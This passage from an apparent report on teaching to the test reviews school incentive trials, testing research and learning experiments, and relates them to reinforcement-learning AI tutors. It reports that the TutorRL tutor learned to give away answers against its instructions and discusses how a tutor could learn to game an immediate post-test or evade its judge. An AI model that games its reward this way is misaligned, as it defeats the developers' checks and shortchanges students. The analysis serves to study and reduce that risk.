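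### Unfamiliar questions inside the rewarded test

*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) proposed putting the audit inside the rewarded test. Most questions would stay the same, and the rest would be audit items, which cover the same important knowledge but break the patterns teachers have come to expect. For percentages, a familiar item might ask for the price of an $80 jacket after a 25% discount. An audit item might give the original price of $80 and the reduced price of $60, and ask for the percentage change.

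In an invented example, students answer these shares of the two kinds of question correctly:

| | Before the rewards | Three years later | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar items | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Audit items | 50% | 55% | 5 points |

After three years the gap between familiar and audit items is 25 points, but 10 of those points were there at the start, perhaps because the audit items were harder. The estimate of inflation is the gain on familiar items minus the gain on audit items, 20 − 5 = 15 points. This assumes that real learning would have raised both scores equally. Ideally, the testing agency would put both kinds of item on a common scale before teachers had time to adapt.

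That is difficult in practice, because predictable patterns may not show until after two or three rounds of testing. Audit items that the agency adds later have no baseline free of inflation. Researchers can still compare schools. If one school has a gap of 25 points and another a gap of 15, the first probably has about 10 points more inflation. But they can't tell how much inflation the two schools share.

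It is also hard to decide how unusual an audit item should be. If it is too similar to the familiar items, coaching will raise scores on it too, and if it is too different, it may test something else. A short set of audit items will give an unreliable estimate for a single school, while a long set takes up testing time.

Audit items might discourage narrow preparation as well as detect it. How much they discourage it would presumably depend on their weight in the score, as in the earlier example of ten minutes of drill or explanation.

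Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) reported the first three trials of audit items in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*. They used mathematics tests in three grades to see whether the items could detect score inflation that earlier research had documented. The items often worked as expected, even though severe biases in the trials made inflation harder to detect. But testing agencies have shown little interest. The Nonpartisan Education Review quotes Koretz as writing in 2020 that the few proposals for redesigning tests in this way "have not affected practice".

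AI developers could adopt the idea more easily than schools. They can easily give a simulated student extra questions, and they can measure its scores on both familiar and audit items with the untrained tutor, a baseline that schools often lack. If training then raises scores on familiar items much more than on audit items, the tutor has probably learned to teach to the test. Results from the 1991 parallel form suggest that the audit items would need more than new numbers or a new story, because third-graders whose scores were badly inflated did almost as well on new questions of the usual kind.

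## Teacher bonuses in Kenya and India: the same incentive with different tests

In two trials, one in western Kenya and the other in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, researchers randomly chose schools where primary school teachers could earn bonuses based on their pupils' test scores. They compared these schools with similar ones that got no offer. None of the American comparisons between two tests had randomly chosen which schools would face pressure. In Kenya, pupils improved on the exam used to award bonuses but apparently on little else. The Indian pupils improved on every kind of question the researchers looked at, and also in subjects that earned no bonus.

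### Kenya: prizes for district exam results

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, analysed a programme that the Dutch charity International Child Support ran in 1998 and 1999. A random draw picked 50 of 100 schools that the Ministry of Education considered particularly in need of help. Prizes went to whole schools, based on the average score of all pupils in grades 4 to 8 on the annual district exams. The prizes were goods, ranging from bed linen and a blanket worth about $26 to a suit worth about $51, or 21% to 43% of a teacher's monthly salary. Of the 50 schools, 24 won a prize, half for high scores and half for improvement.

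The district exams were almost entirely multiple choice. The charity also set its own exams, which did not affect the prizes. These were multiple choice in the first year and mostly fill-in-the-blank in the second. The table shows the prize schools' lead over the comparison schools in standard deviations, with the exam results adjusted for earlier scores.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year after the prizes ended |
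|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| District exams (rewarded) | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Charity's exams (unrewarded) | 0.05 | −0.02 | data from 27 schools only |

Schools' scores under the prize formula rose more than pupils' exam scores because the formula also counted pupils who missed the exam. The charity gave those pupils zero for the English essay and 15 out of 100 in each of the other six subjects, where guessing would earn about 25. It did this to stop schools from pushing weak pupils out. But sitting the exam cost a family about $2, and some enrolled pupils skipped it, so teachers could also raise the school's average by getting more pupils to take it.

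By the second year, exam participation was 7 percentage points higher in the prize schools. The formula counted an absent pupil as about 13 points on average, while a typical pupil who sat the exam scored 38, so each extra participant added about 25 points to the school's total. Seven more participants per hundred pupils therefore raised the average by about 1.8 points, while better scores among those who sat the exam added only about 1 point. Roughly two-thirds of the rise in the formula score came from attendance on exam day. The dropout rate did not change, so no more children were in school than before.

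Teachers' everyday work did not change much either. On unannounced visits, researchers found about 20% of teachers absent from the comparison schools, and the prizes made no measurable difference to absence. Nor did they change homework or how teachers taught when observed. (Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the programme, but their pupils' reports showed no increase.) Test preparation outside normal lessons did increase. In the second year, head teachers in the prize schools were 7.4 percentage points more likely to report such sessions.

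Some of the gain seems to have come from test technique. In the charity's second English exam, pupils from the prize schools scored 3.6 percentage points higher on the harder multiple-choice questions and 2.2 points higher on the fill-in questions. They were also more likely to get at least one of the multiple-choice questions right, perhaps because teachers had told them never to leave a blank. But there were only four of these questions, so the evidence is thin. Pupils may also have crammed for the district exams, since the largest gains came in geography, history and religion, where memorising probably matters most.

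The main comparison is less certain than it looks in the table. The estimate of −0.02 for the unrewarded exam is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.14 to a gain of about 0.11, and the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded exams is not statistically significant. The evidence for a narrow effect consists of several weak results in the same direction.

It is also unclear how much the pupils retained. *Teacher incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2003), an earlier version of the study, reported that the gains disappeared when the programme ended. The 2010 article reached a weaker conclusion. The prize schools' lead on the district exams was smaller the following year and no longer statistically significant, but many pupils had left the sample by then. The results could not rule out that pupils had kept everything, kept nothing, or forgotten at a normal rate.

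### Andhra Pradesh: bonuses on a mixed test

Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, studied 300 government-run rural schools over two school years, from 2005 to 2007. In 100 schools each teacher could earn a bonus for the progress of their own pupils, in another 100 the teachers shared in the progress of the whole school, and the last 100 had no bonus. The first-year formula was

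bonus = 500 rupees × (average gain in percentage points − 5), if the gain was above 5.

An average gain of 15 points earned a teacher 5,000 rupees, or about $110, when the typical salary was 8,000 rupees a month. The first test took place just after the summer holidays, so the threshold of 5 points allowed for what children had forgotten. Every pupil's progress counted towards the average, which gave teachers little reason to concentrate on children near a pass mark. A pupil who missed the final test counted as having made no progress.

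Educational Initiatives, an Indian testing company, wrote the mathematics and language tests. About 70% of the questions were "mechanical", meaning they looked like the standard exercises in the textbook. The other 30% were "conceptual" and tested the same skill in an unfamiliar way. If the textbook asks for 34 + 28, a conceptual question might ask for the missing number in 34 + ? = 62. The conceptual questions resemble the audit items that Koretz and Béguin proposed for American tests, and they were part of the rewarded test from the start. Outside teams gave the tests, checked who was taking them and marked them the same day.

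After two years the pupils in bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. Muralidharan and Sundararaman then split the questions in several ways to see whether drill could explain this:

- On mechanical questions the bonus schools did significantly better. On conceptual questions they also did significantly better, and the two improvements did not differ significantly. The article leaves the figures to tables available on request, so it is hard to judge how close they were.
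- On questions that had appeared in an earlier test, the lead was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 3.9 on new ones.
- On multiple-choice questions the lead was 4.2 points, compared with 3.7 on the rest. The gap was wider in language (4.2 and 2.7), where it was statistically significant, so test technique may have helped a little there.

To put these leads in perspective, pupils in the schools without bonuses answered only about a third of the new questions correctly.

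The researchers also tested science and social studies, which earned no bonus. Pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.11 standard deviations in science and 0.18 in social studies. This lead almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much each pupil had improved in mathematics and language. They concluded that teachers had probably done nothing special in the unrewarded subjects. Pupils who had become better at reading could cope better with the tests.

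As in Kenya, teachers did not come to work more often, and observers saw no difference in their lessons. In interviews, however, 64% of teachers in the bonus schools said they had specially prepared pupils for the tests, compared with 32% in the other schools. More of them also reported giving practice tests (30% compared with 14%) and teaching extra classes after hours (16% compared with 5%).

Muralidharan and Sundararaman find these answers credible because teachers who reported such activities, including extra classes and practice tests, generally had pupils who improved more. For extra homework, which Kenyan teachers had overstated, the correlation was small and not statistically significant.

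*Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011) followed the trial for five years. Pupils who spent all of primary school under the individual bonuses were ahead by 0.54 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.35 in language. This is strong evidence that the gains can build up while the bonuses continue. It doesn't test retention, because these pupils' teachers were earning bonuses throughout.

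### Can the tests explain the difference?

Teachers in both countries responded by preparing pupils for the test, often outside normal lessons. The results may have differed because this preparation taught pupils different things in each country. Preparing for a multiple-choice exam with a familiar format gives pupils practice in that format, while preparing for a test with unfamiliar questions requires more knowledge of the subject.

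The Kenyan results over time fit this explanation. In the first year, when both exams were multiple choice, the prize schools had the same small lead on each. A gap between the two leads appeared in the second year, when the unrewarded exam switched to fill-in-the-blank questions. But by then teachers had also worked out how the prizes operated, so either change could be responsible.

The comparison is also limited because the Indian conceptual questions counted towards the bonus, so teachers had a financial reason to prepare pupils for them. The Kenyan study measured wider learning with a separate exam that didn't affect the bonus. The Indian pupils' success on the conceptual questions is encouraging for anyone designing a better reward, but it doesn't show that they would also have done better on a different mathematics test that didn't count towards the bonus.

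The science and social studies results come closer to showing this. Glewwe and colleagues suggested that skill at taking tests might explain even those gains, since some of the questions were multiple choice. The lead on other kinds of question in mathematics and language makes that explanation less likely, but doesn't rule it out in the unrewarded subjects.

The two schemes also differed in ways unrelated to the tests:

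- A typical Kenyan school had 12 teachers, about half of them in the grades that counted, while an Indian school had three. A Kenyan teacher's own effort therefore made less difference to the reward. Within the Indian trial, individual bonuses produced a lead of 0.28 standard deviations after two years and shared ones 0.15. But even the shared bonuses worked, so this can't be the whole explanation.
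- Only about half of the Kenyan schools won anything, whereas any Indian teacher or school above the threshold earned a bonus.
- Kenyan teachers had a cheap way to raise the formula, by getting more pupils to sit the exam. In India the bonuses made no significant difference to which pupils took the tests.
- The Kenyan programme was explicitly temporary. Indian teachers were told in the first year that theirs would probably continue, which may have made it more worthwhile to change how they taught.

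The true results may also be closer together than the estimates. The Kenyan trial had a third as many schools as the Indian one, and the top of the plausible range for its gain on the unrewarded exam, 0.11, equals the Indian gain in science. Neither trial offered the same bonus on two different tests, so the results don't establish that the Indian test caused the whole difference.

### When the measured task competes with the rest

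*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard economic theory of such incentives, and teachers' pay is one of its opening examples. Suppose a teacher divides time between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which it does not. A bonus for basic skills makes the teacher work harder on them, but it can also change how much time the teacher spends on higher-order thinking.

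If we ignore the risk that bonuses impose on teachers, the best bonus for an extra hour's worth of basic skills is

bonus = *v*₁ − *s* × *v*₂,

where *v*₁ is the value to pupils of another hour on basic skills, *v*₂ is the value of another hour on thinking skills, and *s* is the number of hours of thinking skills that each extra hour on basic skills displaces. (In the original, *s* is a ratio that describes how work on one task changes the effort needed for the other.)

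If *v*₁ is 10 and *v*₂ is 8, the best bonus is 2 when each extra hour on basic skills displaces a full hour on thinking skills, and 6 when it displaces half an hour. When the tasks are complements, *s* is negative, because doing one makes the other easier. For example, a teacher who has prepared a clear lesson on fractions may find it easier to set a good puzzle about them. If each extra hour on basic skills leads to another half hour on thinking skills, the best bonus is 14, which is more than the basic skills are worth by themselves.

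The result is starker when a worker cares only about total hours and not how they are divided, because any bonus for one task then draws all the time to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder renovating a house, whose speed is easy to measure but whose care is not. If the job is worthless without care, they prove that a fixed wage is best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The builder is willing to work some hours without a bonus and will divide them as the owner asks, but a bonus for speed would leave no time for care.

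Glewwe and colleagues found no sign that the Kenyan pupils' results on unrewarded measures fell, as they should have if competition of this kind had been strong. Preparation sessions took place in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays, so they probably displaced few ordinary lessons.

In Muralidharan and Sundararaman's version of the theory, good teaching and test drill both add to learning and scores, but at different rates. As in the earlier example of ten minutes of drill or explanation, a bonus can do harm if drill raises scores more than good teaching does but adds less to learning. They give two reasons why this might not happen in India. Exam preparation is so central to Indian schooling that it may not differ much from good teaching. Many teachers also do very little to begin with. A national study found that a quarter of teachers were absent on any given day and that fewer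 than half were teaching.

When teachers have this much spare time, extra work can help pupils even if each hour teaches them less. Suppose a teacher gives 10 hours of good lessons a week, and pupils gain 5 units of learning an hour, for a total of 50. If a bonus leads the teacher to switch to 20 hours of test practice, at 3 units an hour, the pupils gain 60.

Low effort can't explain why the Indian trial had better results than the Kenyan one, since Kenyan teachers were absent almost as often as Indian teachers. It may help explain why neither trial found any harm. Muralidharan and Sundararaman also mention bonus experiments in New York and Tennessee, which had no effect on learning. Perhaps teachers there had less spare time, though other explanations are possible.

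The Indian gains spread to science, apparently because pupils used their better reading in that subject, without any extra science teaching. This differs from complementary tasks in Holmstrom and Milgrom's sense, because their theory concerns the teacher's effort.

### Announcing the test or keeping it secret

Predictable questions encourage narrow teaching, but an unpredictable test isn't always better. Edward Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) shows why with the example of police on a road. If police are few and drivers don't know where they are, the risk of a fine is so small that everyone speeds everywhere. Announcing their positions at least slows the traffic there. If police are plentiful or fines are high, secrecy is better, because drivers obey the limit on the whole road.

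The same reasoning applies to a syllabus. Suppose that it has 100 topics, that a test will cover 20 of them, and that knowing a tested topic is worth 10 points to a pupil. If the topics are secret, each has a one in five chance of appearing, so learning it is worth 2 points on average. Whether it is worth the effort depends on the pupil:

| Effort needed to learn a topic | Topics learned if the test is secret | Topics learned if it is announced |
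|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 100 | 20 |
| 5 points | 0 | 20 |
| 12 points | 0 | 0 |

Lazear concludes that pupils who find learning hard do better with a clearly defined test, and that efficient learners do better with one they can't predict. He also recommends well-defined tests for younger children and more open-ended ones for advanced students. A larger reward strengthens the case for keeping the test secret. If a tested topic were worth 30 points, each topic would be worth 6 on average under a secret test, and the pupil in the middle row would learn all 100.

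The argument depends on what is announced. Telling pupils that the test will cover right-angled triangles may lead them to learn about triangles, but telling them that the sides will be 3 and 4 leads them to memorise 5. Lazear's model treats a tested topic as something the pupil either learns or doesn't, so it leaves out coaching on the incidental features of a question. The Indian tests were a reasonable compromise. Pupils began with an average mathematics score of about 18%, and most questions followed the textbook, but teachers couldn't rely on the textbook format for all of them.

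### What changes when the teacher is a trained model

An AI tutor faces the same competition for time, and its limits are probably stricter. A TutorRL conversation lasts at most 16 turns, with no extra sessions in the evenings or holidays, so turns spent rehearsing the steps of the tutored problem leave fewer for anything else. In a school where teachers do little, a narrow bonus might still help, and one of the main reasons is that teachers could fill idle hours with teaching. An AI tutor has no idle hours. But training can make it more skilful. If it starts out explaining badly, learning to explain well could help students on both tested and untested questions.

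Professional norms are a bigger difference between teachers and AI tutors. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a fixed wage assumes that people will do some good work without a bonus. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the behavior it gets from earlier training and written instructions. Reinforcement learning easily overrides this behavior because it changes the model itself. TutorRL, for example, learned to give away answers against its instructions.

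Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can also protect one task by restricting the activities that compete with it. TutorRL's penalty for giving away solutions works like such a restriction, but it only deters giveaways that its judge can detect.

A model also gets far more practice at raising its reward. Kenyan teachers had one prize ceremony a year, and before the first one some hadn't realised that absent pupils lowered their school's chances. The effect on the score used to award prizes grew from 0.13 to 0.22 standard deviations in the second year. A single pass through TutorRL's 10,000 training problems, with eight conversations on each, gives 80,000 scored attempts. If a shortcut exists and the tutor sometimes uses it by chance, the tutor is much more likely to learn it in training than a school is in two years. The modest distortion in Kenya is therefore a poor guide to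 how much a tutor might distort its teaching.

Making the reward smaller wouldn't help much. A teacher may ignore a small bonus, and a teacher who dislikes risk may need extra pay to accept an uncertain bonus. But TutorRL's training divides differences in reward by their spread, so halving every reward has no effect. The training responds instead to the relative weight of the things being rewarded.

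Lazear's reason for announcing a test also changes with an AI tutor, which doesn't get tired and won't give up on a topic because it is unlikely to be tested. But training can still stall if the post-test is so unfamiliar that the simulated student fails after all eight conversations, since every conversation then gets the same score and the tutor has nothing to learn from. A developer might therefore begin with questions close to the tutored problem and broaden them as the student starts to succeed, much as Lazear recommends for children as they advance.

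## Air Force Academy professors: good immediate scores and weaker later ones

Researchers in the Kenyan trial lost track of too many pupils to establish whether the gains lasted. Students at the United States Air Force Academy are easier to follow, because they can't choose their professors for core courses or avoid the courses that come next. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, compared students' grades in introductory calculus with their grades in later courses that build on it. They concluded that the professors who raised calculus grades the most tended to harm their students' later grades. Their evidence for harm is weaker than this conclusion suggests, but laboratory experiments give independent reasons to distrust a test taken straight after teaching.

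### Random classes and common exams

The Academy requires about 30 core courses. A student who struggles with calculus and plans to major in history still has to take Calculus II and six engineering courses. The registrar's algorithm forms classes of about 20. It spreads women evenly across the classes, then male recruited athletes, then everyone else, and within each group it places students at random. Carrell and West had records for 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007.

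Calculus professors all follow the same syllabus, and their students sit the same exams at the same time. One professor marks question 1 for every student, another marks question 2, and so on, so a lenient marker can't give their own class much of an advantage. Professors don't set their own quizzes or assignments. But they get a copy of the exam in advance, so they can teach to the test.

Carrell and West estimated each calculus professor's effect on students' grades in calculus and in later required courses that depend on it, such as physics, statistics and aeronautics. They adjusted for students' admission test scores and other characteristics. They call the effect on later grades "deep learning", though it could reflect study habits as much as understanding.

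The researchers also tested whether students had really been assigned to classes at random, by checking whether professors in later courses seemed to affect students' earlier calculus grades. A later professor can't have affected those grades, so any such effect in the data would mean that the assignment wasn't random. The economist Jesse Rothstein had found such an effect in school data, where fifth-grade teachers seemed to affect their students' fourth-grade scores. At the Academy, the estimated effect was practically zero.

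### How the two sets of grades compare

A professor one standard deviation better than average at raising calculus grades raised them by about 0.05 standard deviations, or 0.6% of the points in the course. Calculus professors differed by about as much in their effect on later grades. These effects are small, since a gain of 0.05 standard deviations would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 52nd.

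If the same teaching helped with both, professors who were good for calculus grades should also have been good for later ones. To see how much of the calculus effect persisted, Carrell and West divided the covariance of the two effects (how far they rise and fall together) by the variance of the calculus effect:

persistence = −0.0004 / 0.0028 ≈ −0.14.

A value of 1 would mean the whole effect persisted, and 0 would mean none of it did. The paper cites studies of school teachers that put the value at 0.2 to 0.5 after one year. A negative value means professors who raised calculus grades lowered later ones a little. But the covariance could plausibly be anywhere from −0.0051 to 0.0043, so this calculation alone can't rule out full persistence or serious harm.

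Carrell and West also ranked the professors by their effects on calculus grades and on later grades, and found a correlation of −0.68 between the two rankings. The professor with the worst effect on later grades ranked seventh for calculus grades and sixth in students' evaluations. The rankings probably exaggerate the negative relationship, because they use estimates for individual professors, which contain a lot of error. The variances and covariance in the same analysis imply a much weaker correlation of about −0.15.

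The differences between kinds of professor are more convincing. The figures below are in standard deviations of the professors' estimated effects, so even the largest corresponds to at most about 0.04 standard deviations in a student's grade.

| Calculus professor | Effect on calculus grades | Effect on later grades |
|---|---|---|
| Associate or full professor, compared with lower ranks | −0.69 | +0.70 |
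| More than three years' teaching at the Academy | −0.79 | +0.66 |
| One point higher on students' rating of how well the instructor helped them learn | +0.54 | −0.45 |

The results for experience and student ratings are statistically significant in both columns, while those for rank are borderline. Chance seems unlikely to explain why experienced professors look worse on one measure and better on the other. Still, the two columns aren't independent evidence, because Carrell and West calculated both from the same estimates.

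The calculus exam seems to have been a reasonable test of what students knew, though it may have been a poor guide to what their professor had contributed. Classes taught by the same professor differed from one another by about 0.16 standard deviations, three times as much as professors did, and these differences carried over almost completely to later courses.

### Why later grades might suffer

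Nobody observed the lessons, and Carrell and West say they can only speculate about the cause. One possibility is that less experienced professors teach to the test, sticking closely to the material on the exam, while experienced ones cover more and give students a deeper understanding.

Students may also have learned bad study habits. Someone who got a good grade from a professor who taught to the test might overestimate their ability, or expect later professors to teach the same way, and so work less. The paper's last explanation is that students who did badly in calculus worked harder afterwards to make up for it. In that case, the professors whose students got low calculus grades didn't teach better, and those students did well later because they were disappointed with their grades and worked harder.

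The difference between these explanations matters for AI tutors. A child could become complacent or try to make up for a bad grade, and a training program that uses a simulated student with fixed parameters would miss those effects.

### Rereading and self-testing

Psychologists can test the effect of delay more directly by choosing the teaching method themselves. The distinction that Soderstrom and Bjork draw between performance during practice and lasting learning began with research on animals and motor skills. In a 1930 experiment, rats that wandered through a maze for ten days without a reward performed as if they had learned little. Once they found food at the end, they quickly did as well as rats that had been rewarded from the start, which showed that they had already learned the maze.

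In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) found a case where performance was misleading about which of two study methods was better. In their first experiment, 120 undergraduates read short passages about the sun and sea otters for seven minutes. They then spent another seven minutes either rereading the passage or writing down everything they could remember, without being told what they had missed. In a second experiment, 180 students each had four periods of reading or recall. The table gives the share of the passage students recalled on the final test.

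| | After 5 minutes | After 2 days | After 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, then reread | 81% | 54% | 42% |
| Read, then recalled | 75% | 68% | 56% |
| Read in all four periods | 83% | no test | 40% |
| Read in three, recalled in one | 78% | no test | 56% |
| Read in one, recalled in three | 71% | no test | 61% |

In both experiments, the method that led to better recall after five minutes led to worse recall after a week. In the second, students who only read the passage went through it about 14 times, but a week later they remembered much less than students who had read it between three and four times and recalled it three times. Yet those who only read were the most confident that they would remember the passage, rating their chances at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for those who practised recall most.

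The first experiment is the fairer comparison because in the second, each recall period lasted ten minutes and each reading period only five, so the recall groups spent more time on the material. In both experiments, recall practice was the same task as the final test, and Roediger and Karpicke suggest this is one reason it worked. The results therefore don't count against rehearsing for a test as such. They are good evidence about retention, but they don't show whether students could use what they remembered on a different kind of problem.

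### Blocked and mixed mathematics practice

Mathematics textbooks usually follow each lesson with a set of problems on that lesson, which researchers call blocked practice. In mixed practice, or interleaving, consecutive problems require different methods. Rohrer and Hartwig (2023), in *Spaced and Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, illustrate the difference with the problem of finding how far a bug is from its starting point after it crawls 24 cm east and then 7 cm north. The answer is 25 cm, by the Pythagorean theorem, but the problem doesn't mention a triangle. Students who meet it in a set of Pythagorean problems already know which method to use, but in a mixed set they have to work that out.

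Rohrer and Taylor (2007), in *The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning*, taught college students to find the volumes of several unusual solids. Students who practised one kind of problem at a time solved far more of the practice problems than students who mixed the kinds, but did much worse a week later. Mixing also normally spreads each kind of problem over a longer time, which itself helps memory. To separate the two effects, Taylor and Rohrer (2010), in *The Effect of Interleaving Practice*, kept the spacing the same while children practised four kinds of problem. Mixing still made practice harder and doubled scores a day later. The children's errors suggested that mixing had mainly helped them match each problem with the right procedure.

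In a classroom experiment, Rohrer, Dedrick and Burgess (2014) found a large benefit from mixing problems that didn't look alike, as reported in *The Benefit of Interleaved Mathematics Practice*. This suggests that mixing helps with more than similar-looking problems, which are easy to confuse. American Educator's *Interleaving in Math* (2020) also describes a later classroom study by Rohrer's group, which tested students at two delays.

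| | When students were scored | Blocked practice | Mixed practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| College students (2007) | during practice | 89% | 60% |
| The same students | one week later | 20% | 63% |
| Fourth-graders (2010) | one day later | 38% | 77% |
| Seventh-graders (2014) | two weeks later | 38% | 72% |
| Seventh-graders (2015) | one day later | 64% | 80% |
| Seventh-graders (2015), separate test group | one month later | 42% | 74% |

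More drill of the same kind is a poor substitute. The 1929 experiment with word lists found that extra study still helped up to 28 days later, but *Increasing Retention without Increasing Study Time* (Rohrer and Pashler, 2007) reports shorter-lived benefits. Students who went through a vocabulary list ten times instead of five did noticeably better after one week, but had almost no advantage after four. In a mathematics experiment, students who did nine practice problems scored no better one or four weeks later than students who did three. In another, students who solved four problems in one sitting scored 49% a week later, barely more than the 46% scored by students who solved only two. Students who split four problems between two sittings a week apart scored 74%.

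### From the laboratory to a school year

In Rohrer's largest classroom trial, 54 seventh-grade classes in Florida were randomly assigned to mostly blocked or mostly mixed worksheets. All the students worked on the same problems over several months, and only the order differed. Every class then did the same mixed review. Rohrer and Hartwig report that on an unannounced test about a month later, students who had done mostly mixed practice scored 61% and the others 38%. IES, the federal education research agency that funded the trial, puts the difference at 0.83 standard deviations.

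The trial is strong evidence that mixed practice can work in ordinary classrooms. What Works Clearinghouse's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2020), a government review, gave the trial's design the highest rating. But the trial didn't test students straight after practice, so we can't tell whether the ranking of the two methods changed over time.

Later trials have found smaller or shorter-lived benefits. In *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, Matlen reports preliminary results from a larger American replication that delivers the problems online over a whole school year. Among the first 813 students, those who did mixed practice were ahead by 0.18 standard deviations four weeks later, which was borderline statistically significant. The benefit is less than a quarter as large as in Florida.

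*A Year of Desirable Difficulties* (Kremer, Gray-Lobe and colleagues, 2023) describes the most serious counterexample. The study compared blocked and mixed practice for a year in fifth-grade classes at low-cost private schools in Nigeria. On end-of-term tests, taken about five weeks after students had met the average topic, those who did mixed practice scored 0.28 standard deviations higher. On a test of the whole year's work, when the average topic was almost five months old, they scored only 0.03 standard deviations higher.

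The year-end result is imprecise (plausible values range from −0.28 to +0.34), and fewer students took that test. But the fall from 0.28 to 0.03 was statistically significant (p = 0.02), so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Kremer and colleagues point out that these schools held weekly revision lessons and frequent exams, which may have given students in the blocked classes enough mixed practice to catch up over the year.

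The benefit also differed between students. On the termly tests, mixed practice raised scores by 0.54 standard deviations for students who had started one standard deviation below average. Near the top of the year-end results, scores were 0.33 lower with mixed practice than with blocked. This suggests that a tutor that gives every student the same kind of practice may help some and hold others back.

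### The wrong order in a training loop

A post-test straight after a lesson can therefore put two teaching methods in the wrong order. Suppose an AI tutor had its student reread in four of its eight conversations and practise recall in the other four, and that the student behaved like the average undergraduate in Roediger and Karpicke's first experiment. TutorRL's update subtracts the average reward and divides by the spread:

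| | Reread | Recalled | Average | Spread | Signal for rereading | Signal for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 minutes | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.03 | +1 | −1 |
| After 1 week | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.07 | −1 | +1 |

Training on the five-minute test would lead the tutor to use more rereading, and training on the one-week test would lead it to use less. The 6-point lead after five minutes would push the tutor as hard as the 14-point lead after a week, because dividing by the spread removes the difference in size. Real scores would vary within each method, which would weaken both signals. TutorRL's simulated student answers with the whole conversation still in its context, so its post-test is more immediate than any in the experiment.

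New questions don't necessarily solve this. Rohrer and Taylor's students did well in blocked practice on problems they hadn't seen, because they knew which formula the next one would need. If a developer tested students on a new problem of the same type instead of the tutored one, a tutor that drilled one method could still get the better reward.

Mixing several types of problem in the post-test should help, since students would have to choose the method themselves. Some of the advantage of mixed practice appeared after only a day, so developers might not need to wait weeks to detect it. But none of these experiments gave students a mixed test within minutes of practice, so it isn't clear how much teaching to the test an immediate mixed test would detect.

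A delay doesn't guarantee the right answer either. Kremer and colleagues used each term's results to predict mixed practice's lead at the end of the year. They predicted 0.24 standard deviations, but the actual lead was 0.03. A developer who rewarded a tutor for results after five weeks, because five months was too long to wait, could make the same mistake.

### Teachers who raise scores and adult earnings

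There is also good evidence that immediate test scores can identify teachers who do lasting good. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (2014), the economists Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff linked school records from a large American city to tax records for more than a million children. One year with a teacher who was one standard deviation better at raising test scores increased a student's earnings at age 28 by about 1.3%. It also made students more likely to go to college and less likely to have children as teenagers.

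Only about a quarter of the effect on test scores themselves remained after three or four years. So a teacher can make a lasting difference that barely shows up in later test scores, perhaps by teaching persistence or good habits. The same could be true of calculus professors whose students got ordinary grades in later courses.

The two studies can both be right if school teachers and Academy professors differ from one another in different ways. Suppose that general teaching skill, *a*, helps students both now and later, while concentrating on the exam, *e*, helps now at the expense of later:

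immediate gain = *a* + *e*
later gain = *a* − *e*

If skill (*a*) and concentration on the exam (*e*) are unrelated, the covariance between the immediate and later gains is the variance of *a* minus the variance of *e*. When teachers differ mostly in skill, those with good immediate results tend to have good later ones. With a standard deviation of 3 for skill and 1 for concentration, the correlation is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. With 1 for skill and 1.2 for concentration, it is −0.18, close to what the Academy figures imply, even though teaching to the test does the same damage per unit in both cases.

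This fits what is known about the two settings, though nobody has tested it. Carrell and West cite studies in which a school teacher one standard deviation above average raises scores by about 0.1 standard deviations, twice the effect of a calculus professor equally far above average. Academy professors also teach a fixed syllabus to strong students, which may make differences in teaching skill matter less.

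Schools don't usually assign children to teachers at random, so Chetty and colleagues checked their estimates by looking at teachers who moved between schools or grades. When a teacher with a high estimate arrived, scores rose about as much as predicted. Rothstein repeated this analysis with North Carolina data in a 2017 paper. He found the same rise, but the new teacher's students had also tended to do better the year before, which suggests that the schools were getting stronger students at the same time. Chetty and colleagues replied that this pattern arose largely because the same test scores were used to estimate teachers' effects. Rothstein concluded that the estimates were moderately biased and that the long-run effects were sensitive to how researchers adjusted for differences between students.

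Another economist, Moshe Adler, objected that an earlier version of the study had found no significant effect on earnings at age 30. The researchers replied that too few of the students had reached that age for a precise estimate. The Academy study is less prone to bias because the Academy assigned students to classes at random, but its main estimate is much less precise and comes from one selective military college.

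Incentives may matter more for AI tutors than any of these disputes. Most of the teachers whom Chetty and colleagues studied had little at stake in their students' scores. The researchers warned that scores might become less informative if schools used them to judge teachers, who might then cheat or teach to the test. They also excluded the 1% of classes with the highest estimated teacher effects, because the score patterns in those classes looked like cheating. An AI tutor in training, by contrast, is rewarded or penalised for every lesson. Training may well improve its general skill at first, but if improving that skill further becomes harder than focusing more closely on the post-test, the reward will favour the closer focus.

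## EDUARDO: rewarding success on an unseen variant

A developer can reduce the reward a tutor gets from focusing on the post-test by testing the student on a problem the tutor has never seen. In 2026 Macina and colleagues published a training recipe called EDUARDO that does this. It keeps TutorRL's simulated student and most of its training loop. After the conversation, however, the student answers a variant of the tutored problem instead of the problem itself, and can no longer read what the tutor wrote.

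The researchers trained four Qwen models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They also trained versions of the smallest tutor with one part of the training method removed. This is close to the ideal experiment, which would compare two tutors that start from the same model and differ only in the reward. Testing students on the tutored problem instead of a variant barely changed how well they did on new problems, but the tutor's teaching seems to have become worse.

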